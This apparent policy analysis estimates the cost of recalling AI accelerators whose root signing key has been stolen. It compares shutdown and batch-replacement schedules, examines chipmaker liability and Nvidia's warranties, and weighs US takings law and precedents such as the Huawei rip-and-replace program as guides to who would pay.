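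The high rents may not last. One executive told The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40% within weeks. A 40% cut would bring the $4 rate down to $2.40, close to the price in the guarantee. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that AI startups were trying to offload capacity they had committed to. However, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) cites an index in which the rent for a B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that Nvidia also told investors in November that cloud companies were using all the computing capacity it had supplied, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so.

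None of these prices covers the market well. 聯合新聞網, citing TechCrunch, notes that most of the data comes from neoclouds rather than the hyperscalers that own most of the chips. A range of $4 to about $7 seems reasonable for the base case.

Switching a chip off saves little. Bernstein puts the electricity for a one-gigawatt data center at about $1.3 billion a year, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, and staff costs at almost nothing. The old fleet and its cooling would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, so a shutdown saves about 35 cents per chip-hour. After subtracting that saving, each lost chip-hour is worth $3.65 at the six-year rate and $6.84 at the late November rate. The whole fleet would lose $44 million to $82 million a day, or less if the chips would have been idle part of the time anyway.

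### Three schedules

The owners could shut down the whole fleet at once, replace it in batches while the old chips run, or wait for the chips to retire. To compare these options, suppose that the chips are one year old, have a useful life of six years and would cost $17 billion to replace. Suppose also that trustworthy replacements start to arrive three months after the discovery, keep arriving at an even pace for six months, and take one month to install. The three-month delay is a guess, while six months is about how long delivery would take if the owners received a tenth of Nvidia's output.

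On average, the new chips would then enter service seven months after the discovery, 53 months before the old ones were due to be replaced. By the simple formula for early replacement, owners lose 53/72 of the bill, or $12.5 billion, whether the old chips run or stand idle in the meantime.

| Schedule | Compromised chips stay in use | Loss from replacing early | Lost output | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
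| Shut down first | not at all | $12.5 billion | $9.3–17.5 billion | $22–30 billion |
| Replace in batches | 6 months on average, 9 at most | $12.5 billion | $1.3–2.5 billion | $14–15 billion |
| Wait for retirement | 5 years or more | none | none | none |

**Shutting down first** is the only schedule that immediately ends the use of compromised chips, at least among owners who obey. Each chip position is empty for seven months on average. If Vera Rubin racks with a different key were available at once, the average would fall to four months and the lost output would fall to between $5.3 billion and $10 billion.

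**Replacing in batches** costs much less because most old racks keep running until their replacements work. The estimate of $1.3–2.5 billion in lost output assumes that owners switch off every old rack a month before its replacement works. Owners who buy Vera Rubin racks could avoid most of this loss. They would first switch off a tenth of the fleet, about 690 racks, which would free enough power to run about 410 new ones. Those could do the work of more than 1,400 old racks, and from then on new racks would always be working before the old ones were switched off. Lost output would fall to $0.1–0.2 billion, though owners would also have to pay to adapt the power and cooling.

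The regulator could also have owners first replace the chips in machines where forged firmware would do the most damage, and switch off only those machines until the new chips arrive. Immediately shutting down a tenth of the fleet, and replacing those chips at the same average pace as the rest, would cost $0.9–1.8 billion in lost output. Payments that reward early surrender could encourage other owners to hand in their chips sooner.

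Nine months is more tolerable if the mechanism reports location than if it checks licences, because on-site inspections can temporarily replace location reports but not licence checks.

**Waiting for retirement** costs the owners nothing extra, but it has no fixed end. In 2026 even A100s, launched six years earlier, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that every GPU model it tracked rented for 9 to 143% more than a steady six-year decline in value would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. While rents stay this high, owners have good reason to keep old chips running past their sixth year. A regulator who chose this schedule would need to set a final date, and would have to do without the mechanism or pay for inspections for years.

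The totals also leave out losses to the buyers whose deliveries go to the recall instead. If these buyers waited three months for the same amount of computing capacity, they would lose computing time worth $4–7.5 billion at the same rents. They would bear this loss under either fast schedule, and it wouldn't appear in the accounts of the owners who received the chips.

### When the schedule costs as much as the hardware

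At late November rents, shutting down first loses $17.5 billion in output, slightly more than the $17 billion hardware cost. At the six-year rate, the loss is a little over half the hardware cost. The schedule can therefore matter as much as the hardware price, but only if owners switch off their chips long before replacements are ready. If they replace the chips in batches, lost output is at most 15% of the hardware cost.

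The value of lost output exceeds a $17 billion replacement bill after about seven months of idleness at the late November rate, or nearly thirteen months at the six-year rate. As a rough check, the 中财网 article says that a cloud company earns back the cost of its chips in about nine months at current rents, so nine idle months would cost about as much as buying the chips again.

Replacing compromised chips a month sooner costs their owners about $0.24 billion, the value of the extra month of useful life they lose, if the chipmaker can deliver a month earlier. Switching the fleet off a month before the new chips arrive costs them $1.3–2.5 billion. It would therefore be worth paying Nvidia, or the customers ahead in the queue, a substantial sum for faster delivery before ordering a general shutdown.

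The cost gap between shutting down the compromised chips first and replacing them in batches widens if the chip design has to change. Each extra month before the first replacements arrive adds $1.3–2.5 billion to the cost of shutting down first. If they took a year to arrive instead of three months, the lost output would reach $21–40 billion, well above the price of the hardware. Replacing the chips in batches would cost no more than it would without the delay, but the last compromised chips would keep running for a year and a half.

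Replacing a larger fleet also takes longer. Matching the capacity of every accelerator that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would cost $150–170 billion. If a tenth of Nvidia's output went to replacements, this would take about three and a half to four years at the October-quarter rate. Faster growth in production would shorten that, but many of the older chips would still be due for retirement before their replacements arrived. Switching off more than 12 million H100-equivalents at once would remove a fifth or more of the world's AI computing capacity.

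## What the chipmaker would owe

In the base case, replacing one-year-old chips in batches would cost owners $14–15 billion in lost service life and output. The owners would bear these losses unless a court, a contract or a new law shifted them to someone else. They would probably seek compensation from the chipmaker first.

### Arguments for and against charging the chipmaker

The chipmaker decides whether to add a spare key and how many chips share one fingerprint, and it usually guards the private half of the key. An owner can do none of this. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it.

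A test for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 helps to put numbers on this. A firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

*B* < *p* × *L*

- *B* is the cost of the precaution.
- *p* is the probability of the loss that it would prevent.
- *L* is the size of that loss.

If there is a 1% chance that someone steals the key during the fleet's life, and a spare key would prevent the whole $14 billion loss, then *p* × *L* is $140 million, or $280 per GPU. Both assumptions are illustrative, but even a 0.1% chance would justify spending $28 per GPU. A spare fingerprint takes a few hundred extra fuses on a chip that sells for about $35,000, so it would probably cost less than that, even with the expense of guarding a second private key somewhere else.

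The chipmaker has a good defence if a government made these decisions. A law might prescribe a single key, or an agency might insist on holding the private key itself. If the agency held the key, the chipmaker could not have prevented the theft, though it might still be at fault for leaving out a spare key that the law allowed.

The chipmaker could also argue that the chip still computes as well as when it was sold, and that the owner is losing money because a regulator wants the chip taken out of use. This argument is strong against an owner who only wanted computing power, but weaker against a cloud company that paid for Confidential Computing and can no longer promise its customers that their data is safe.

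The most serious objection to full liability is that it would discourage firms from building governance mechanisms. A chip without a mechanism has no governance function for a regulator to restore, so a firm that adds one voluntarily takes on a risk of many billions of dollars that its competitors avoid. If the law required a mechanism in every chip, firms could not avoid the liability by leaving the mechanism out, but they could lobby for the weakest version.

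However, capped liability can still encourage precautions. If a spare key cost $10 per chip, or $5 million for the fleet, a chipmaker that expected a 1% chance of theft would save money by adding one if its liability exceeded $500 million. A cap of a few billion dollars would therefore preserve most of the incentive, as long as the chipmaker did not badly underestimate the chance of a theft.

### What owners could claim in court

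An owner could sue for breach of a warranty, which is a seller's promise about the goods. Some warranties are express, such as a written statement that a chip supports a certain feature. American law also implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but sellers can disclaim it and limit what they owe under express warranties.

A warranty normally concerns the condition of goods at delivery, and a chip delivered before the theft had a secure key at that point. Owners who bought chips after the theft but before anyone discovered it would have a better claim.

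Product liability law applies even when the owner has no contract with the manufacturer, and an owner could argue that a chip without a spare key has a defective design. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars buyers from recovering purely financial losses under tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. In *East River Steamship* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, reasoning that commercial buyers can protect themselves by negotiating the price and the warranty. Most American states have a similar rule, and a stolen key injures nobody and damages no other property.

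Owners could instead claim that the chipmaker was careless with the key, but courts have been less consistent on such claims. The closest comparison is banks that had to reissue payment cards after thieves stole card data from another company. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected Sovereign Bank's negligence claim against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, relying on Pennsylvania's version of the economic loss rule. In 2013 another appeals court allowed banks to sue the payment processor Heartland under New Jersey law, partly because the banks were an identifiable group who might otherwise have had no remedy. Pennsylvania's highest court narrowed its rule in 2018, in a case about stolen employee records. Owners might therefore succeed in some states and fail in others.

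A chipmaker that knew of the theft and kept selling the chips would face much greater legal risk, because neither the economic loss rule nor a contractual cap on liability reliably protects against a fraud claim.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would not help companies that own accelerators either. It covers software and weak cybersecurity in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, lost data and damage to private property.

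### What Nvidia's warranties cover

The contract therefore matters most between businesses. The largest buyers negotiate their contracts privately, but Nvidia publishes warranties for its graphics cards, workstation cards and small DGX Spark computers. One of the workstation cards, the Quadro GV100, uses the same chip design as the V100 data-center accelerator.

The workstation warranty lasts three years and covers "manufacturing defects or hardware component failures". Nvidia promises to repair the card or, if that is impossible, replace it, possibly with a refurbished one. The warranty does not cover software or pass to a second owner. It also excludes lost revenue, business interruption and the cost of buying a substitute, and caps Nvidia's total liability at the amount the customer paid Nvidia for the product.

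An owner whose accelerators rely on a compromised key would probably get nothing under such terms. The circuits work, the fuses hold the fingerprint the factory intended, and the theft of a key from the chipmaker is not a hardware failure. The DGX Spark warranty is even more explicit, ruling out any obligation for hardware without "defects in materials or workmanship".

The cap would matter less than this definition of a defect. If owners paid $28 billion for the racks in the base case, a cap equal to the purchase price would be high enough to cover the full cost of new hardware. But the exclusions would rule out compensation for the $9.3–17.5 billion of output lost if the fleet were shut down first. The words "paid by you to NVIDIA" could also cause a problem for owners who bought their racks from a server maker, because they paid Nvidia nothing directly. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its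 filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July, lists cloud companies, AI developers and public bodies among its indirect customers.

Commercial use in data centers voids Nvidia's warranties for GeForce gaming cards and the DGX Spark, but the warranty for its workstation cards has no such clause. Warranty Week's *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses* is therefore too broad when it states that such use voids the warranty on Nvidia's GPUs. In its filing, Nvidia also attributes most of its recent warranty provisions to the division that sells data-center hardware, which would make little sense if those products had no warranty.

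Enterprise customers can also buy support contracts. Under one replacement service that Nvidia describes, the company pays for shipping in both directions if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods are cleared for export. The customer must return the old equipment within ten days of receiving the new. This is close to the batch schedule, although ten days would be too short if installation takes a month. The service covers failed equipment, so a chipmaker would have to agree to extend it to working chips.

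Some customers may have obtained better terms. Nvidia discloses that it has agreed to indemnify other parties for matters including product liabilities, and that many of these agreements have no stated maximum. It has not recorded any liability for them. A hyperscaler buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips could insist on a clause covering stolen keys before signing its next order, which would be far easier than winning a lawsuit afterwards.

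### Who paid in earlier cases

Chipmakers have sometimes paid for replacements without a court order. In 1994 a mathematics professor found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, and after IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, Intel offered a free replacement to anyone who asked. It took a charge of $475 million, about a fifth of its net income that year.

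Intel acted faster in 2011, when it found that a new chipset (the companion chip that connects a processor to disks and other devices) could wear out early. It stopped shipments, corrected the design and paid for repairs and replacements, which cost several hundred million dollars. In both cases the hardware itself was faulty, and Intel had to protect its reputation with customers who would soon buy another computer.

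The closest precedent for a stolen key is a breach at the security company RSA, also in 2011. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about once a minute. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number stored in it at manufacture. Intruders stole information about the tokens from RSA's network, and attackers then used it against the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. The tokens still worked, but customers could no longer trust them, and RSA offered many of them replacements. RSA's parent company, EMC, took a charge in the tens of millions of dollars.

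RSA's customers had a strong reason to accept replacement tokens, since a compromised token let strangers into their networks. The case shows that a vendor may take responsibility for a stolen secret, but it is weak evidence that one would do so for accelerators, which cost a thousand times as much per device as tokens.

A vendor that can fix a flaw with software usually doesn't replace the hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that let a program read data it should not see. They affected most computers then in use. Intel and other companies issued patches, some of which slowed the machines down, and changed the hardware only in later designs. There was no general recall, and a federal court in Oregon dismissed a class action by Intel's customers. A chipmaker whose key was stolen would presumably also prefer a software fix, but it could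 offer one only if it could switch the chips to a spare key.

A dispute over Estonia's identity cards is the best guide to what a determined customer can recover. Estonians use private keys stored on the card's chip to log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. Gemalto supplied the cards, with chips made by Infineon. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues discovered that Infineon's software picked the numbers used to make keys from too small a set. An attacker with enough computing power could work out a card's private key from its public key, without touching the card.

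The researchers' warning reached the Estonian government at the end of August. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of cards, most of those in use, and replacing them all would have taken many months. The government restricted access to the database of public keys to make an attack harder. Engineers then found that the same chips could generate secure keys with an elliptic-curve algorithm. From late October, cardholders could install new software and keys from a home computer or at a police office. In early November the government suspended the old certificates, which link a key to a person, and gave cardholders until the end of March 2018 to update. The update worked because the cards could accept new keys and already supported a second algorithm, but an accelerator with one fixed fingerprint could not be fixed this way.

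Estonia's police and border guard, which issues the cards, then sued Gemalto for well over €100 million. The lawsuit focused on a separate allegation, that Gemalto had created some private keys outside the chips, although the contract required keys to exist only on the card. In 2021 they settled for a few million euros. The settlement is weak evidence of who was legally right, but even a state with a direct contract and a specific allegation of breach received only a small fraction of its claim, after more than two years. Owners who had bought accelerators through a server maker, on standard terms, would be unlikely to do better.

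### Whether Nvidia could pay

Nvidia's warranty provisions are far too small for a recall of this size, and press reports have exaggerated them. Warranty Week (2026), a newsletter that collects such figures from company accounts, reports that Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024. BGR's *Nvidia's Newest GPUs Are Costing 1,000% More In Warranty Claims* puts Nvidia's reserve at $8.22 billion at the end of the year, but Nvidia's own accounts show $2.81 billion in January 2026 and $2.94 billion in July.

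The larger figure, $8.22 billion, looks like the sum of four quarterly balances. Nvidia reported $1.29 billion for January 2025, $2.08 billion for April and $2.14 billion for July, so an October balance of $2.71 billion would produce exactly that total. Adding the balances makes no sense because most of the same money appears in each.

In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia added $720 million, or 0.4% of its revenue, to its warranty provisions. At that rate, it would set aside at most about $110 million for the racks in the base case. That is reasonable for ordinary failures, which affect a few chips at a time, but a stolen key affects every chip at once.

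Nvidia's profits are a better guide to what it could pay. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026:

| Replacement bill | Amount | Share of one quarter's net income | Multiple of the July warranty provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New GPUs for the existing racks | $17 billion | 26% | 6 |
| The same GB300 racks again | $28 billion | 43% | 10 |
| As many Vera Rubin racks | $54 billion | 83% | 18 |
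| Equal capacity for everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 | $150–170 billion | 230–260% | 51–58 |

The $17 billion bill is 36 times what Intel set aside for the Pentium, but it equals 24 days of Nvidia's profit at the October rate. Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share repurchases in that quarter, enough to buy every rack in the base case again. At the end of July it held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities and had $33.4 billion of debt.

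These bills are at market prices, while Nvidia would pay only what the chips cost to make. In the October quarter, production costs were about 25% of its revenue, and Nvidia expects that share to peak at 28–29%. If the same range applies to the replacement GPUs, $17 billion worth of them would cost Nvidia $4.3–4.9 billion.

If owners paid only for the extra years of service they gain from new chips, those with chips three years into a six-year life would pay half of the $17 billion, and Nvidia would still take in more than its production costs. If the chips were one year old, owners would pay $2.8 billion and Nvidia would fall $1.5–2.1 billion short of its production costs. Because that shortfall is much smaller than the full $17 billion price, a voluntary offer like Intel's is more plausible than it might seem. The true cost to Nvidia would be higher while chips are scarce, because it could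 have sold each replacement chip to another customer at full price.

Nvidia's cash also has other uses. Of its $390 billion in supply commitments, $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027 and $203 billion in the following fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations, mostly rent and power for data centers that OpenAI will use in Ohio. Nvidia has not yet had to pay anything under these guarantees, and the Ohio ones do not start to take effect until fiscal 2029.

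If a key theft forced neoclouds to switch off their chips, they would lose the income that pays their rent just as the bill for replacing the chips arrived. Nvidia has guaranteed some of their leases, for up to $3.5 billion as of July. If the neoclouds could not pay, Nvidia would cover part of the chip owners' losses even if no court held it liable for the theft.

Nvidia is unusual, though. A smaller chipmaker with as many accelerators in use could go bankrupt and leave the owners' claims unpaid.

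### Dividing the bill by fault

Several parties may share the blame for a theft, and courts often divide damages accordingly. Each party pays

payment = share of fault × loss

The parties here are the designer of the chip, whoever guarded the key, and the regulator that set the rules. With a loss of $14 billion, and with fault split evenly wherever two of them are to blame, the payments would be:

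| What went wrong | Chipmaker | Separate key custodian | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker left out a spare key and lost the only one | $14 billion | none | none |
| The chipmaker left out a spare key, and a careless custodian lost the only one | $7 billion | $7 billion | none |
| The law forbade a spare key, and a careless custodian lost the only one | none | $7 billion | $7 billion |
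| Everyone took proper care, and a well-equipped thief still got every key | none | none | none |

The even split is only an illustration. A court might decide that a custodian who left the key on an ordinary office computer deserves far more than half the blame. It could also reduce an owner's compensation if the owner had refused a remote update that would have solved the problem.

Responsibility for some losses does not depend on who caused the theft. If a regulator orders an immediate shutdown when batch replacement would have been safe enough, the owners lose a further $8–15 billion in output. The chipmaker has a good argument for not paying for that loss, because it did not make the decision.

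How much the chipmaker owes also depends on who covers the share of a party that can't or won't pay. Under joint and several liability, an owner can collect the full amount from any party at fault, which then has to recover the rest from the others. Suppose the careless custodian was a federal agency. American law shields federal agencies from many negligence claims, so the chipmaker could end up paying the whole $14 billion despite being only half at fault. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, and the owners would bear the agency's $7 billion unless the government agreed to compensate them.

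A rule based on fault would also leave owners with the whole loss when everyone took proper care. This could happen if a foreign intelligence service stole a well-guarded key and its spare, even though the owners had less control over the key than the chipmaker did. A law could instead require the chipmaker to supply replacements at production cost whoever was to blame, and to pay more only if it had been careless. In the base case, owners would then pay Nvidia $4.3–4.9 billion for the GPUs instead of $17 billion. The owners, their insurers or the government would still have to cover the remaining cost.

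## What governments would owe and how they have paid before

An order to replace working accelerators would cost their owners money for the sake of other people's security, so owners would argue that the public should pay. They could cite *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the US Supreme Court explained that the Constitution requires compensation so that the government cannot make a few people bear a burden that the whole public should share.

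A regulator that has to pay also has a reason to let owners replace chips in batches, because the extra $8–15 billion cost of an early shutdown would come out of its own budget.

However, much of the money would go to some of the world's richest companies. Based on their share of Nvidia's sales, the five hyperscalers would probably collect more than $7 billion of a $14 billion payment in the base case. A promise of public money would also give the chipmaker less reason to guard the key and its customers less reason to demand a spare. Any fund set up in advance would have the same problem.

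A government could pay the owners quickly and then recover the money from a careless chipmaker. It would probably need a new law to recover the money, because under existing law the economic loss rule could block its claim, just as it could block the owners' claims. It could also refuse to pay large companies unless the Constitution entitles them to compensation.

### When American law requires payment

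The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. The government may regulate property without paying, even if the regulation lowers the property's value. Cases about raisins, cedar trees and rifle parts show that it can be hard to tell whether an order takes property or regulates it.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus civil penalties. An appeals court had sided with the government, partly because it thought the Constitution protected movable property less than land.

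The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for land, according to SCOTUSblog's summary. The government also cannot make growers give up some of their raisins without payment as a condition of selling the rest across state lines. Congress therefore might still have to pay for surrendered chips, even if it made every chip sale conditional on a promise to give up the chip without payment.

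The cedar case, *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), favours the government. Red cedars can carry a fungus that does them little harm but ruins nearby apple trees. Virginia ordered owners to cut down cedars close to orchards, let them keep the timber and paid them nothing for the lost value of the standing trees. The Supreme Court upheld the order because the state had to choose between two kinds of property and could prefer the more valuable one. Like the cedar, a compromised accelerator serves its owner well while the harm falls on others.

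Bump stocks let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018, after a gunman used them to kill 58 people, the federal government classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. Owners sued for compensation. Kaplan (2019) dismissed one such claim in *McCutchen v. United States* under the police power, the government's authority to protect public health and safety. On appeal, the Federal Circuit also denied compensation, but for a different reason. Federal law already banned machine guns when the owners bought the devices, so they had never had a right to keep something the government could validly classify as one.

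These rulings looked like strong support for refusing to pay until 2024, when the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule. The compensation claims then revived. Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, allowed the manufacturer Slide Fire to pursue payment for more than 85,000 devices that it says were worth $350 to $1,200 each, or $30–102 million in all. The judge rejected the government's argument that an order to destroy property does not physically take it. No court has awarded money yet, and an appeal could reverse the ruling.

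For chips, much would depend on when Congress acted. Kaplan's reasoning would help a government that called compromised accelerators a danger to the public, whatever the law was when owners bought them. The Federal Circuit's reasoning would help only if an earlier law already restricted such chips. No such law existed in December 2026, so owners of the Blackwell Ultra chips already in use could argue that they had no duty to give them up when they bought them. Later buyers would have a weaker claim if Congress first passed a law requiring owners to retire chips whose root key is stolen. That law might not defeat their claim entirely, because the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying property after a restriction takes effect does not automatically rule out compensation.

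Congress can also avoid the question of compensation by letting people keep what they already own. When it banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully owned, partly to avoid a large compensation bill, as Smith notes. It could similarly require a sound key in new accelerators and wait for owners to retire the old ones.

### Surrender, destroy or stop using

A regulator could word its order in three ways, and the wording could change what the government owes by billions of dollars:

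| Order | Closest precedent | Compensation for the base case |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender the chip | Raisins | About $14 billion |
| Destroy the chip | Cedars and bump stocks | Anything from nothing to about $14 billion |
| Stop using the chip | Limits on land use | Probably nothing if temporary, uncertain if permanent |

The $14 billion assumes that a court would value one-year-old GPUs with a six-year life at five-sixths of the $17 billion that new ones cost. The government would argue that the theft had already made the chips less valuable, and owners would reply that the chips still compute as well as before. Courts do not normally compensate for lost business, so owners would probably bear the lost output themselves, even if they were ordered to surrender the chips. That loss would be $1.3–2.5 billion in the base case if they replace the chips in batches.

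Compensation for an order to destroy the chips is the hardest to predict. If Smith's reasoning stands, such an order has the same effect as an order to surrender them, because the owner must give up the property either way or face punishment. If courts instead treat compromised chips like diseased cedars, owners will receive no compensation. Slide Fire may also seek the cost of destroying its stock, but only because the rule that required the destruction was unlawful. A chip owner facing a valid order could not use that argument to recover the cost of removal and witnessed destruction, which might reach $1.4 billion.

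If the government only tells owners to stop using their chips, courts would probably apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking, so a government that ordered a seven-month shutdown might owe nothing for $9.3–17.5 billion in lost output. A permanent ban would give owners a better claim, but in *Lucas* (1992) the Court remarked that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

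The order that costs the treasury least therefore leaves compromised chips in their owners' buildings, where someone could switch them on again. The regulator would have to keep inspecting them, and owners would have no financial reason to cooperate. Congress could avoid both problems by offering to pay for surrendered chips even where the Constitution does not require it.

Foreign owners might have separate claims under investment treaties.

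### How the United States paid to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment

Congress has paid companies to remove working equipment considered a security risk. A March 2020 law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, to list dangerous network equipment and reimburse small carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of it. The law mainly targeted equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

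At first, only carriers with 2 million or fewer customers were eligible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025) and an earlier edition. Congress raised the limit to 10 million in December 2020 but still gave the smaller carriers priority. Carriers had to remove equipment if they joined the program or received certain federal subsidies. A government could put similar pressure on chip owners by refusing to buy cloud services that run on compromised chips. Owners who were free to decline the government's business would have a weaker claim for compensation.

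Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion, but the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion, so in 2022 carriers received only 39.5% of their approved amounts. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the money in March 2025 and raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100%. Level 3, part of a much larger telecommunications company, received the remainder, which covered just under 30% of its approved costs.

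The extra money started a one-year deadline, which for most carriers expired on 8 May 2026. By 15 June, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 smaller-carrier projects as finished, or 42%. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by late May, about 30% of the approved costs. It had also given 26 carriers up to six more months (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026), and it granted four more extensions in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026).

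Some of the carriers' delays would not recur in a chip recall. Carriers had to reach remote towers and wait for permits on federal land, whereas accelerators sit in far fewer buildings, with good road access. But shortages could delay a recall too, because accelerators are also scarce. About 35% of the carriers that filed the latest status reports had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier.

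The funding gap is the more worrying precedent. Carriers waited more than two years for Congress to cover the shortfall. Most projects had still not been certified as complete more than six years after the law passed, long enough for a Blackwell Ultra chip with a six-year life to be retired. If Congress initially funded 39.5% of a $14 billion payment for the base case, owners would be $8.5 billion short, and most would have good reason to keep the old chips running until the rest of the money arrived.

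The gap between budget and cost could easily be larger for chips than in the Huawei program, where approved costs came to 2.6 times the first appropriation. If Congress budgeted $17 billion for new GPUs and owners then won the right to one Vera Rubin rack for each rack they gave up, the bill would be $54 billion, or 3.2 times the budget.

The FCC program seems to have kept waste low. Its reviewers compare claims with a catalog of typical prices and check whether the new equipment does more than the old. They have judged fewer than 0.1% of payments improper. A similar check on replacement chips would help stop owners from charging the public for an upgrade.

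Fines have been small. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a carrier that had twice refused to let inspectors in. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that another provider agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment. Either sum is less than half the price of one GPU, so fines on this scale would hardly deter an owner from secretly keeping a $4 million rack. The FCC can also demand that a carrier repay everything it has received, and a similar threat would do more to deter an owner of accelerators.

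### Longer deadlines in Europe

Britain and Germany left most of the cost with the operators and gave them more time. In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and it did not compensate them. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. BT, one of the largest operators, estimated its own cost at about £500 million.

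Germany's three main mobile operators agreed with the government in 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' management software in the rest of those networks by the end of 2029. These agreements did not include compensation either.

A long deadline reduces the loss because equipment loses value with age anyway. For one-year-old GPUs in the base case, three years' notice would cut the loss of service life from $14.2 billion to $5.7 billion, and five years' notice would eliminate it. But waiting is riskier for chips than for Huawei equipment, which operators can keep using under closer supervision, because a chip's licence check gives no protection once someone misuses the stolen key.

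In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would require telecom operators across the European Union to remove equipment from suppliers judged to be high-risk within three years, according to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’*. The proposal covers mobile, fixed and satellite networks, and would replace voluntary guidelines that member states had followed unevenly.

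Member states have since weakened it. By September they wanted a more flexible deadline that took account of the risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). In early December they dropped a clause that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, attributes this to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU would keep the power to ban or remove individual suppliers' equipment. The law has not yet passed.

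The operators evidently expect to pay, since the chief executives of 17 of them warned that compulsory removal could drain the money they need for 5G and 6G networks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). That newspaper belongs to the Chinese government, which opposes the proposal, but European telecommunications, cloud, car and electricity groups have made similar complaints in a joint letter reported by the Greek trade publication InfoCom. They ask for realistic deadlines that fit the life of the equipment and warn that restrictions on AI hardware would make data centers more expensive and slow their expansion.

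The same letter proposes that restrictions based on a supplier's identity should apply only to components the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation. A stolen root key gives the thief part of that power. There would therefore be a case, under the industry's own test, for treating a compromised accelerator as a security risk even if the chipmaker is trustworthy.

### Where the money could come from

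Compensating the owners in the base case would cost a government about $14 billion. The table shows what it would take to raise that in one year from three sources. It assumes that Nvidia's data-center sales continue at the October-quarter rate, about $430 billion a year, and, for illustration, that exports covered by a fee make up a quarter of them.

| Source | What would raise $14 billion in a year | Cost per $35,000 GPU |
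|---|---|---|
| General taxation | About 0.2% of US federal spending, or just over $100 per household | None |
| Charge on all Nvidia's data-center sales | 3.3% of the price | $1,140 |
| Fee on exports only | 13% of the price | $4,550 |

General taxation spreads the cost most widely, and the Treasury can borrow the money immediately. But households would be compensating hyperscalers, which would be hard to defend in Congress. Congress took more than two years to cover a $3.08 billion shortfall for small carriers, many of them rural, and might take even longer to approve a payment more than four times as large that went mostly to technology companies.

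A charge on new chips would put the cost on the industry. Hyperscalers are the largest buyers of new accelerators, so they would finance much of their own compensation. While chips are in short supply, Nvidia could probably pass most of the charge on to its customers, including new companies that never owned a compromised chip and would be paying to compensate their competitors. Extending the charge to other chipmakers would lower the rate, but firms that had protected their keys would then be paying for another firm's failure to do so.

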